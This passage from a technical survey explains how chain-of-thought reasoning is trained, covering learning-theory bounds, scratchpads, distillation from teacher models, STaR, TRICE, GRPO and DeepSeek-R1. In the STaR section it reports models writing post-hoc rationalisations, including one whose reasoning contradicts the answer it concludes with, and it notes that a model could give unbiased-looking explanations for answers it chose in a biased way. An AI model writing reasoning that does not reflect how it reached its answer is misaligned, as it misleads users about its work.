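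Hanneke and colleagues also removed the $\log T$, proving that when the steps are available and the VC dimension is finite, the number of examples needn't grow with the length of the chain. They found that with answers alone, the number can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the rules. A long chain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that answer-only learning needs many examples.

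Their bound could still depend far more on the complexity of the rules than necessary. In November, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, reached the optimal rate of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ for binary tokens. Their simple method trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and combines their votes on every token. Each predictor may make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but most of them are usually right at any given step. Learning to write a 1,000-token chain therefore takes the same number of examples, up to a constant factor, as learning to predict a single token, even though one wrong token anywhere counts as a failure.

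These results address how the number of examples depends on the length of the chain, and their bounds still contain $1/\varepsilon$. CoT information addresses the $1/\varepsilon$ factor, so the two reductions can be combined. Both the 2025 and 2026 chain-length results assume the same rule at every step. If each step had its own rule, the number of examples would grow with $T$ even with full traces.

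### A ceiling on the saving

The rules so far are deterministic, whereas a language model's trace is usually one random sample among many. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, extended the theory to this case. Their learner has to predict the probability that the final binary token is 1, and ε is the average penalty for getting this probability wrong, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a chain of $M$ tokens and a success probability of two thirds, they proved that

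$$m_{\text{answer}}(\varepsilon) \le \frac{40M}{\varepsilon}\left(1 + m_{\text{CoT}}(\varepsilon/24)\right)$$

where $m_{\text{answer}}$ and $m_{\text{CoT}}$ are the numbers of examples needed with answers alone and with full traces.

It follows that if a finite number of traces is enough to learn a set of rules to any accuracy, a finite number of answers is enough too. Supervising the steps can therefore reduce the number of examples needed, but it can't make an otherwise unlearnable set of rules learnable. With 1,000 tokens and ε = 0.01, though, the leading factor in the bound is four million. This factor can't be lowered much in general, because for some sets of rules the gap between the number of answers and the number of traces needed is proportional to $M/\varepsilon$. Some dependence on $M$ is expected, since a trace of $M$ binary tokens can carry up to $M$ bits of information and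 an answer carries at most one.

The ceiling also assumes that the trace learner must reach an error 24 times smaller than the other learner's. If both must reach the same error, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. However, the sets of rules used to show this are built around one particular value of ε, so the result has little bearing on ordinary tasks.

The proof works by guessing the missing traces. It runs the trace-based learner on every possible combination of traces for a batch of $n$ prompts, then uses further answers to combine the resulting predictors into a good one. One combination must be the true one, so the candidates always include a good predictor. But there are $2^{nM}$ combinations, which means about $10^{60}$ runs for ten prompts with 20-token traces. So even when answers alone contain enough information to find the rule, there may be no practical way to find it.

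### Examples and computing time

Parity shows how much the two requirements can differ. Suppose the input is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is whether a secret selection of 50 of them contains an odd number of 1s. There are about $10^{29}$ possible selections, but any wrong one gives the wrong answer on half of all inputs. By the earlier calculation, 101 examples with answers alone are enough to rule out every wrong selection with 95% probability.

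Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can't use this. A selection with one wrong bit does no better than a random guess, so nothing shows that it is nearly right. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies et al., 2022) compares training with and without intermediate results for such problems. When the target includes the intermediate results, each one depends on only a few bits of the text so far, and a simple sequence model learns the task in a number of gradient updates that grows polynomially with input length. Without them, the model stays close to chance for almost all secret selections unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

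Other algorithms can still do well from answers alone, because each answer is a linear equation modulo 2, and a program can solve 100 or so of those almost instantly. This method fails once a fixed fraction of the answers is flipped at random, and no efficient method is known for this noisy version of parity. Doron-Arad and colleagues proved that, if none exists, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a simple family of random token generators from answers alone. In this family, the probability of the next token depends on a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn the family from full traces. The number of examples needed differs much less. For chains of $d^2$ tokens, it is roughly proportional to $d$ with traces and to $d^2$ without them.

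Joshi and colleagues had found the same pattern for the deterministic version, in which the next bit is 1 whenever the weighted sum passes a threshold. Finding the weights from traces is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently, whereas learning efficiently from answers alone would contradict standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption. They call this difference in computing time "perhaps the biggest advantage of Chain-of-Thought training".

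### When the steps come from somewhere else

Nearly all of these results assume that the supplied steps come from one of the hypotheses the learner is choosing among. Under this assumption, extra steps can't increase the number of examples needed, since the learner could always ignore them. In practice, the steps may come from a person or another model, and the network may be unable to reproduce them exactly with any setting of its weights.

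Altabaa and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee then disappears, because some hypothesis gets every answer right but none can ever reproduce the supplied steps. Suppose the hypotheses are different procedures for adding column by column, some of them faulty, and the teacher works out 29 + 57 as 29 + 60 − 3. Every procedure, including the correct one, then fails on every example, so minimising the combined error gives a learner no basis for choosing the correct procedure. A learner that used only the answers would find it in the usual way.

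They also derive a bound for this wider setting, using a modified CoT information that measures how much worse a hypothesis with bad answers must do on the combined error than the best available hypothesis. The number of examples needed grows as one over the square of this quantity. If the quantity is zero, the bound gives no guarantee. Mismatched steps do less harm in language-model training than in this example, because the answer keeps its own term in the loss, so a mismatch weakens the signal from the answer without removing it. Experiments are needed to measure how much unsuitable or unrelated steps harm a real model.

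Even correct steps can violate the assumption that a single deterministic rule generated the data, as when some solutions add by columns and others round first. Hanneke and colleagues list the restriction to one correct output as a limit of their theory, since a theorem can have many valid proofs. Doron-Arad and colleagues allow random generators, which can produce a mixture of methods, but their theorems still require the generator behind the data to be among those the learner considers.

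## Training experiments with reasoning written by people, programs or other models

To test whether written steps help a real network, researchers train copies of the same model on the same questions, some with targets that include steps and others with answers alone. They then compare how accurately the copies answer new questions. If nothing else differs, the steps caused any difference in accuracy.

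### Scratchpads for sums, polynomials and programs

In 2021, Nye and colleagues compared language models trained to write out the carries in addition with models trained to give only the answer. They started with models that had already learned from web pages and dialogue and had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Only models that wrote out the carries learned to add, and only if they were large enough. These models also solved some sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training, and the larger models solved more of them. The answer-only models solved none of these longer sums.

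Other tasks had more varied steps. To evaluate a polynomial, the model wrote the value of each term before the total. For a Python program, it wrote the lines in the order the computer would run them, with the values of the variables at each step.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating polynomials | 10,000 polynomials | 31.8% | 50.7% |
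| Predicting the output of simple synthetic programs | 400 programs | 20% | 41.5% |
| Predicting the output of programs written by people | 374 programs | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same test | 17,000 further programs | 5.1% | 17.3% |

When the training data contained only 374 human-written programs, adding the steps appears to have halved the share of programs for which the model predicted the right output on all three test inputs, but the difference was only about 11 programs out of 212. The model trained with steps was slightly ahead on individual inputs, at 24.6% against 22.0%.

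With more training data, the steps improved results on both measures. Nye and colleagues had a language model write 80 candidate programs for each training problem, then ran the programs through a Python interpreter to record their steps and outputs. Even faulty programs were useful, because the interpreter records what a program actually does. Adding hundreds of thousands of traces from a public collection of programs and millions of single-line examples raised the score to 26.6%.

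Steps did little good when examples were scarce, although learning theory predicts that they reduce the number of examples needed. But the theory assumes a learner that finds a rule fitting every trace. The network trained on 374 programs had evidently not found one, since most of the traces it wrote contained a mistake, and it had to write a whole trace before it reached the output.

### Reasoning after the answer

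Wei and colleagues found evidence that worked examples in a prompt do more than help a model draw on relevant knowledge. They tested this by putting the reasoning after the answer. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 6.5% of a set of school word problems without reasoning, 14.3% when it reasoned first, and 6.1% when it answered first and reasoned afterwards. When it had to join the last letters of two words, it succeeded 5.8%, 77.5% and 0% of the time, respectively.

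Wei and colleagues didn't train any models, but the loss function suggests that order matters in training too. If the answer $y$ comes before the reasoning $z$ in the target, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(z \mid x, y)$$

The first term is the answer-only loss. The second trains the model to justify an answer that is already in the text, which is post-hoc rationalisation by design. At test time the model writes the steps after the answer, so they cannot inform it. Training on them can still help indirectly, because both terms train the same weights and learning to write good explanations may change how the network processes the question.

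### Rationales as a separate exercise

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used this indirect route deliberately. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, wrote rationales for the training questions, and the student was a model with 220 million parameters. The student practised each question in two ways. After the prefix "[label]" it had to give the answer, and after the prefix "[rationale]" it had to give the explanation. The loss is

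$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the explanations. At test time the student receives only the first prefix and answers at once.

They compared this with answer-only training and with the usual format, in which the student writes the rationale and then the answer.

| Test | Answers only | Rationale, then answer | Separate exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
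| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 88.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| A harder version of the same task (ANLI) | 43.6% | 43.5% | 49.6% |
| Commonsense questions | 62.2% | 61.4% | 63.3% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 62.6% | 63.0% | 65.5% |

The gains were small on two of the four tests, but the method could save a lot of data. On e-SNLI, training with separate exercises on one eighth of the examples gave better results than answer-only training on all of them. On the other tests, the method needed between 20% and 75% fewer examples. The theory of supervised steps predicts this kind of saving, and the models achieved it without writing any steps at test time.

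Writing the rationale first barely helped this student model. At test time, a model this small has to rely on its own rationales, and any mistakes in them can affect its answer. Wei and colleagues saw a similar problem with prompting. Most models below 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain of thought, and the small ones wrote fluent but illogical reasoning.

Nye and colleagues found the reverse on addition. They took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never seen a scratchpad, so the benefit for sums depended on writing the steps at test time. This is likely because long sums need more serial computation than the models could learn to do in one pass, whereas judging whether one sentence follows from another needs less. The training schedules also differed. Hsieh and colleagues trained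 models on direct answers and written reasoning together, while Nye and colleagues trained on the reasoning first and direct answers afterward.

Steps can therefore improve answers through what the model learns from them in training, the computation they allow at test time, or both.

| Experiment | Steps in training | Steps at test time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues, separate exercises | Yes | No | Higher |
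| Nye and colleagues, direct answers after scratchpad training | Yes | No | No significant change |
| Wei and colleagues, reasoning first | No, only in the prompt | Yes | Higher in large models |
| Nye and colleagues, scratchpad | Yes | Yes | Higher, given enough data |

### How developers distil traces

Paying people to write reasoning traces in bulk is too expensive, so most training traces now come from distillation. A stronger model, the teacher, writes traces for a set of questions. Developers discard the traces they consider bad and fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the rest.

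*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 training examples. A version of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning wrote several responses to each reasoning question. DeepSeek kept only those with correct answers, which it checked with either fixed rules or another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. Because the raw output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read, DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This filtering made the reasoning used to train student models more readable. DeepSeek then combined the remaining 600,000 or so reasoning examples with about 200,000 on tasks such as writing and translation. The examples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion.

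DeepSeek used this set to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and reports DeepSeek's finding that they outperformed the small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out that the fine-tuned models had no reinforcement learning of their own. Alibaba's later Qwen3-8B also learned to reason by distillation from a larger model.

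Teacher models have since become larger. *CoTranslator* (2026) trains student models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and Kimi-K3 (2.8 trillion). *SoFT* (2026) cites open datasets of a million traces each from the Chinese models GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.5.

Some teachers see the answer before they write the reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 2,674 questions with their target answers and asked it to summarise the reasoning behind each answer, starting with the word "Okay". GPT-5-mini produced a usable trace for 90% of the questions. The student learns to write this kind of text before it answers, although the teacher wrote it to explain an answer it already had.

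### A thousand traces or a million

Two projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, fine-tuned models on only about 1,000 hand-picked examples with difficult questions. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) note in *OpenThoughts* that s1 used a nearly ordinary fine-tuning set-up and improved the model through its choice of data. A thousand examples can't cover much mathematics, so the models had probably already learned most of what they needed, and the reasoning traces taught them to apply it in longer reasoning.

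Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments, changing one choice at a time and usually fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples. Accuracy rose with the size of the dataset, so they scaled their best recipe up to 1.2 million examples. The resulting model scored 53% on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student model, which started from a different Qwen model. In comparisons across dataset sizes, Guha and colleagues' data also gave better results than the small sets from s1 and LIMO.

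The choice of questions made a large difference. For programming, taking questions from only the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3% across eight benchmarks, compared with 36.4% for sixteen sources. Choosing questions that a language model rated as difficult, or to which it gave long responses, also helped. Generating several traces per question with the teacher model worked about as well as collecting more questions, so the final recipe used sixteen traces per question.

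Filtering the teacher's answers did not help. In mathematics, training on randomly selected traces gave an average score of 41.6%, while training on traces verified by a GPT model gave 40.0%. The verifier may have made mistakes, and filtering can shift the mix towards easier questions, so this result doesn't show that correct reasoning is unimportant. Experiments that deliberately train models on wrong or scrambled traces test more directly whether correctness matters.

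Alibaba's QwQ-32B was the best teacher. Models trained on its traces outperformed those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, although R1 itself scored 8 to 23 percentage points higher than QwQ-32B on three of the benchmarks.

### What makes a trace a good target

A teacher's text can be hard for a student model to learn to predict, even when the answer is right. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) names three possible faults in a reasoning trace: missing steps, needless elaboration and unfamiliar expression. The same problem appears in learning theory when no hypothesis available to the learner can reproduce the supplied steps.

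A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, especially in multiple-choice tests, where a guess is often correct. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, therefore compared traces selected by their final answers with traces whose reasoning they had checked by hand. They concluded that stricter selection involves a trade-off, because it leaves fewer training examples.

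In *Compress-Distill*, one of the most thorough comparisons from 2026, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) studied the length of reasoning traces. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Most of the questions were medical multiple-choice questions or algebra problems from Ling and colleagues' 2017 collection. Two other models then shortened each trace, keeping the essential steps. The shortened Qwen traces averaged 14% of the original length when Llama-3.3-70B rewrote them and 9% when Ministral-14B did. The table shows accuracy for students trained on the Qwen traces with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

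| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 62.0% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2% | 83.0% | 81.5% | 78.1% |

Training on full traces gave the best results for every student and both teachers. The advantage over answer-only training is good evidence that steps improve answers, although it combines the effects of richer training data and longer computation at test time. When Griot and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the answer-only Qwen students almost never stopped writing before the token limit, and the smallest scored 0.1%. Those scores reflect failures to stop more than reasoning, so the LoRA runs are the fairer comparison.

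Students trained on shortened traces kept most of the benefit and wrote far less at test time. Cutting off each original trace at the length of its Ministral rewrite usually worked no better than using the rewrite, and was often much worse for the smaller students. The cut-off traces gave a lower training loss than the rewrites because they were easier to predict, so a low loss didn't mean that a student had learned to answer well.

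Longer traces are not always better training targets. The gpt-oss traces were about half as long as the Qwen traces, but training on the full gpt-oss traces gave equal or higher accuracy in all seven pairings of student and training method. This may be partly because small students trained on the longer Qwen traces more often reached the token limit before finishing.

Some text in long training traces appears to do harm. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning that continues after the answer already has enough support. They had another model delete this kind of text from the end of 4,780 mathematical traces with correct answers. The model could only delete text, so the earlier reasoning stayed unchanged.

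Llama-3.2-3B trained on the edited traces scored 45.7% on average across three mathematics benchmarks, up from 36.3% with the originals. Editing a second teacher's traces raised its score from 41.1% to 49.8%. Its responses became 45% shorter with the first teacher's edited traces and 61% shorter with the second's. For a stronger student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose by only about two points, mainly because of a single benchmark.

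Shorter targets alone don't explain the improvement. He and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the editor, and the Llama student trained on traces cut by this model scored 49.3%. When they cut about the same amount of text at random places, the student scored only 29.0%. Random cuts can remove steps that the answer depends on, though, so the test doesn't show how shortening a trace affects the score when the necessary reasoning is intact. He and colleagues also caution that the editor's choices are not a ground truth about which text is harmful.

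To look for a reason, the researchers measured the probability that a separate model assigned to the correct answer after each sentence. It rose through the retained reasoning and fell through the deleted text. A student model trained on the originals has to imitate both parts, and may learn to keep reconsidering an answer it has already reached.

This result is compatible with Griot and colleagues' finding that shortening the reasoning hurt performance. Their rewriting removed around 80% to 90% of the text, probably including some intermediate results, while the deletions here removed only text that came after the answer had enough support. Together, the experiments suggest that students benefit from intermediate results they can learn to reproduce, and that training on text after the conclusion can harm them.

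### Right answers after flawed traces

Higher accuracy doesn't show how a model uses the steps it writes. Nye and colleagues could check every step of each trace the model wrote against the program's actual execution. When they trained on 374 human-written programs, the model predicted the right output for 24.6% of test inputs but wrote a fully correct trace for only 6.7%. A fully correct trace ends with the right output, so nearly three quarters of the right outputs must have followed a trace with at least one mistake. With the largest training set, the figures rose to 46.0% and 41.9%.

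Some of those mistakes may not have affected the output, and the model may have recovered from others. It could also have worked out some outputs from the program itself, which remained in its input.

Wei and colleagues found correct reasoning much more often. They examined 50 right answers that LaMDA gave to school word problems, and the reasoning was sound in 48 of them. But even when the reasoning is sound, the model may not have relied on it to reach the answer.

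## Training experiments with reasoning the model writes itself

A model can also learn from reasoning it writes itself. The developer needs questions with known answers, a way to check the final answers, and a model that already gets some of the questions right. This method doesn't require human-written reasoning, but it checks only the final answer unless the developer adds a grader for the steps.

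### A sum over possible traces

When a model reasons before it answers, its chance of giving the right answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the traces it might write:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Statisticians call $z$ a hidden or latent variable because the training data contain the question and the answer but not the trace. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) and *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) both describe reasoning this way.

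Suppose a model can write only two traces for a question. It writes the first with probability 0.9, and then answers correctly 20% of the time. It writes the second with probability 0.1, and then answers correctly 90% of the time. Its overall chance of answering correctly is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Now suppose the developer collects many attempts, keeps those with the right answer, and trains the model to write traces in the proportions found among them. The second trace accounts for 0.09 of the 0.27, so its share rises from one tenth to one third. If the model's accuracy after each trace stays the same, repeating the procedure gives these figures:

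| Rounds of training | Share of the second trace | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27% |
| 1 | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 68% |
| 3 | 91% | 84% |

The better trace comes to dominate, although the model rarely wrote it at first. The calculation uses only how often a right answer follows each trace, so a valid trace has no advantage unless its validity makes the right answer more likely.

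Real models can write too many reasoning traces to list, so training methods have to work from samples. The methods differ mainly in how they draw the samples and what they do with the ones that fail.

### STaR

Zelikman and colleagues started from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, has five steps:

1. Put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and have the model write a trace and an answer for each training question.
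2. Keep the traces that end in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, mark the right answer in the prompt and ask again. Keep the new trace if it ends in that answer.
4. Take the marked answers back out of the prompts, and fine-tune the original model on all the traces kept.
5. Repeat with the fine-tuned model writing the traces, until accuracy stops rising.

The table gives the accuracy on multiple-choice commonsense questions and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

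| Version of GPT-J | Commonsense questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without step 3 | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On the commonsense questions, STaR came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a GPT-3 model that was about 30 times larger and had been fine-tuned on answers. Even without step 3, STaR had usable traces for only 70% of the training questions and still beat the answer-only model, which trained on all of them.

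The method requires a model that already has some ability. Zelikman and colleagues could not get it started with the older GPT-2, even on addition. GPT-J began with under 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and reached 32% after one round. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on answers alone.

### Showing the model the answer

Without step 3, a question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to training. When the model learned addition without this step, its accuracy on longer sums stayed low until it had learned the next shorter length. With step 3, which shows the model the answers, it learned several lengths at once.

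In the hidden-variable view, the developer wants traces drawn from $p(z \mid x, y)$, the distribution of traces $z$ that precede the right answer $y$ to a question $x$. Zelikman and colleagues hoped to get closer to this distribution by showing the model the answer, a step they called "rationalization". But a model that sees the answer has the easier task of writing any text that can end in it. The fine-tuned model then learns to write such text as if it had not seen the answer.

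In one variant, the training data also included some prompts with marked answers, so that the model would not lose the ability to use them. The model then learned that the marked answer was always right. One question asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the official answer was the train station. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but still concluded, "Therefore, the answer is train station."

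Checking the final answer removes few flawed traces from multiple-choice data. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and simple word associations raise that to about 30%. When asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs, so the answer was a tree. The check works much better on addition, because a wrong line in the working nearly always produces a wrong sum. But even there, when Zelikman and colleagues made sampling more random to collect more right answers, more of those answers followed bad working. Training on them turned the scratchpads into nonsense, and learning stalled.

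Zelikman and colleagues also had 20 people rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation above the untrained model's. They also preferred the trained model's explanations to ones written by people, though Zelikman and colleagues attributed this to the poor quality of the human explanations, which included "This word was most relevant" over 150 times. The raters judged how well each explanation justified the answer, not whether it was faithful. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations could be post-hoc rationalisations, and that the model could give unbiased-looking explanations for answers it chose in a biased way.

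Researchers still use STaR as a baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) warns that training a model on its own successes often harms its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### TRICE

Phan and colleagues at Google worked directly from the sum over traces. Their method, TRICE, raises the average logarithm of the probability of a right answer, which gives more weight to gains on hard questions than average accuracy does. Going from 1% to 2% on one question adds as much to average accuracy as going from 50% to 51% on another, but the logarithm rises by 0.69 in the first case and only 0.02 in the second.

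STaR approximately maximises accuracy rather than the logarithm of the model's chance of success. Compared with maximising the logarithm, this multiplies the training signal from each question by the model's current chance of solving it, so a question the model solves 1% of the time gets one fiftieth of the weight of one it solves half the time. Phan and colleagues give this as the reason STaR tends to abandon hard questions.

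TRICE stores one trace for every question. At each training step, the model writes a new trace for each question in a small batch, without seeing the answer. The new trace replaces the stored one only if it ends in the right answer. The model then trains on the stored traces that are correct, so a hard question keeps contributing to training once the model has solved it.

The full version also learns from failures by lowering the probability of wrong traces. As the model improves, it gives less weight to correct traces. When the model gets 90% of the batch right, a correct trace has a weight of only 0.1, while a wrong one leads to a large correction.

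Phan and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They left its weights unchanged and trained a sequence of vectors placed in front of the prompt. They compared the method with others including rejection sampling, which draws several new traces per question and trains on those that reach the correct answer.

| Training | 27 varied reasoning tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
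| Answers only | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE without learning from failures | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

Learning from failures helped on both GSM8K and the varied tasks. On GSM8K, simple rejection sampling did slightly better than TRICE but learned more slowly for the same amount of computation. STaR did worse than answer-only training on the varied tasks, most of which had only 150 training questions. Phan and colleagues found that the STaR-trained model had practically memorised one set of reasoning traces and kept reproducing them.

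Training on the human-written solutions for GSM8K gave only 58.6% accuracy. Phan and colleagues suggest that imitation puts more weight on style than on substance, because predicting how a person words an argument takes far more information than predicting the argument itself. Traces that a model writes are already in its own style.

Phan and colleagues also tried training a second model, which was given the answers, to supply good traces. At first its traces shrank until they were empty. After some tuning, it wrote the same reasoning it would have written without the answer, right or wrong, and added the correct answer at the end. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between what it wrote with and without the answer was 0.61 for the whole of the reasoning and 42.5 for the final-answer part, so the model was not reasoning backwards from the answer. The training rewarded the right ending and left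 the reasoning before it unaffected, though they didn't formally evaluate the quality of TRICE's own traces.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Reinforcement learning routinely uses failed attempts. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The method needs a baseline to tell which attempts are better. PPO, an older algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the model, that predicts the final reward from a partly written response. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that this prediction is difficult with long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

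DeepSeek introduced a simpler method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its baseline is the average reward of a group of attempts at the same question. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26, so rare successes get a large weight.

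Training then adjusts the weights to raise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, a successful attempt has no further effect once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term penalises drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

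The advantage is assigned to the whole attempt, so every token in it gets the same credit. Suppose a model adding 29 and 57 writes that 9 + 7 = 15, corrects this to 16, and answers 86. The mistake and the correction both get +1. If another attempt has 9 + 7 = 16 but omits the carry and answers 76, its correct first line gets −1. These errors in credit partly cancel over many attempts, because a phrase that is equally common in successes and failures gains nothing on average. Of the two traces, the first has an average advantage of −0.16 and the second +1.42. But an attempt that contains the first trace and still reaches the right answer gets +1.64.

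When all attempts in a group get the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from them. On a question that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in about 85% of groups of 16. GRPO therefore has the same difficulty with hard questions as STaR, but to a lesser degree.

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. This raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

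### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked solutions. It applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only learned to continue text. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. The rewards for a correct answer and for using the markers had equal weight. A program checked mathematical answers against the known answers and ran code against test cases.

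Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts each. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 of the 10,400 steps, then doubled the limit. Training ran for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

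The traces also grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and became frequent only after about 8,000 steps. The reward had no term for length or self-correction. Longer traces with corrections must have led to right answers more often, so GRPO made them more common, as with the second trace in the worked case.

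The model's original training had already prepared it to write this way, since reinforcement learning can only select from what a model sometimes writes. The training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek found that the web pages in it included many answers generated by OpenAI models. Model size also seems to matter. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters started to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer, and didn't improve on AIME problems. A later 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same model fine-tuned on R1's traces instead reached 72.6%.

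Puduppully and colleagues found in a controlled setting that GRPO raised accuracy without making traces more valid.

### How R1 and later recipes differ

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, then had a language model rewrite thousands more the same way. After fine-tuning on this small set, the base model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8% after further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

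R1 often writes "I" in its reasoning, while R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek chose the first-person style because users find it more engaging, but warns that such reasoning may lead them to trust the model more than they should. DeepSeek also says that the vivid style mainly reflects the company's own design choices.

Some of R1's rewards also depended on the reasoning. One increased with the proportion of words in the intended language. It made the language of the reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered coding performance in a test on a smaller model. A reward model for safety graded the entire response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness reward model graded only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere with the reasoning as little as possible.

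Many later recipes use a variant of GRPO called DAPO. As *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes it, DAPO trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. It averages over all the tokens in a group instead of giving each attempt equal weight, and it sets separate limits for raising and lowering probabilities. *Reasoning Curriculum* also drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model and rewards only correct answers, not format, because the penalty and a format reward can both discourage a model from trying new approaches.

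*Ring-Zero* (2026) applies R1-Zero's approach to a model with a trillion parameters and compares four algorithms on the same data. DAPO and another variant, CISPO, strengthen the signal from tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Both raised rewards and lengthened traces faster than GRPO, and they left fewer groups without a right answer. They were also less stable. CISPO was the fastest and the most likely to collapse into near-identical outputs. A fourth algorithm, GSPO, preserved variety but did little to encourage longer traces. The length of a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on the training algorithm, not only on how much reasoning the problems need.

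*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most recipes for training models to reason assume a known reward function, and it searches for one instead. A leading language model proposes reward functions and refines them over several rounds, and the method then combines the best.

### Feedback on each step

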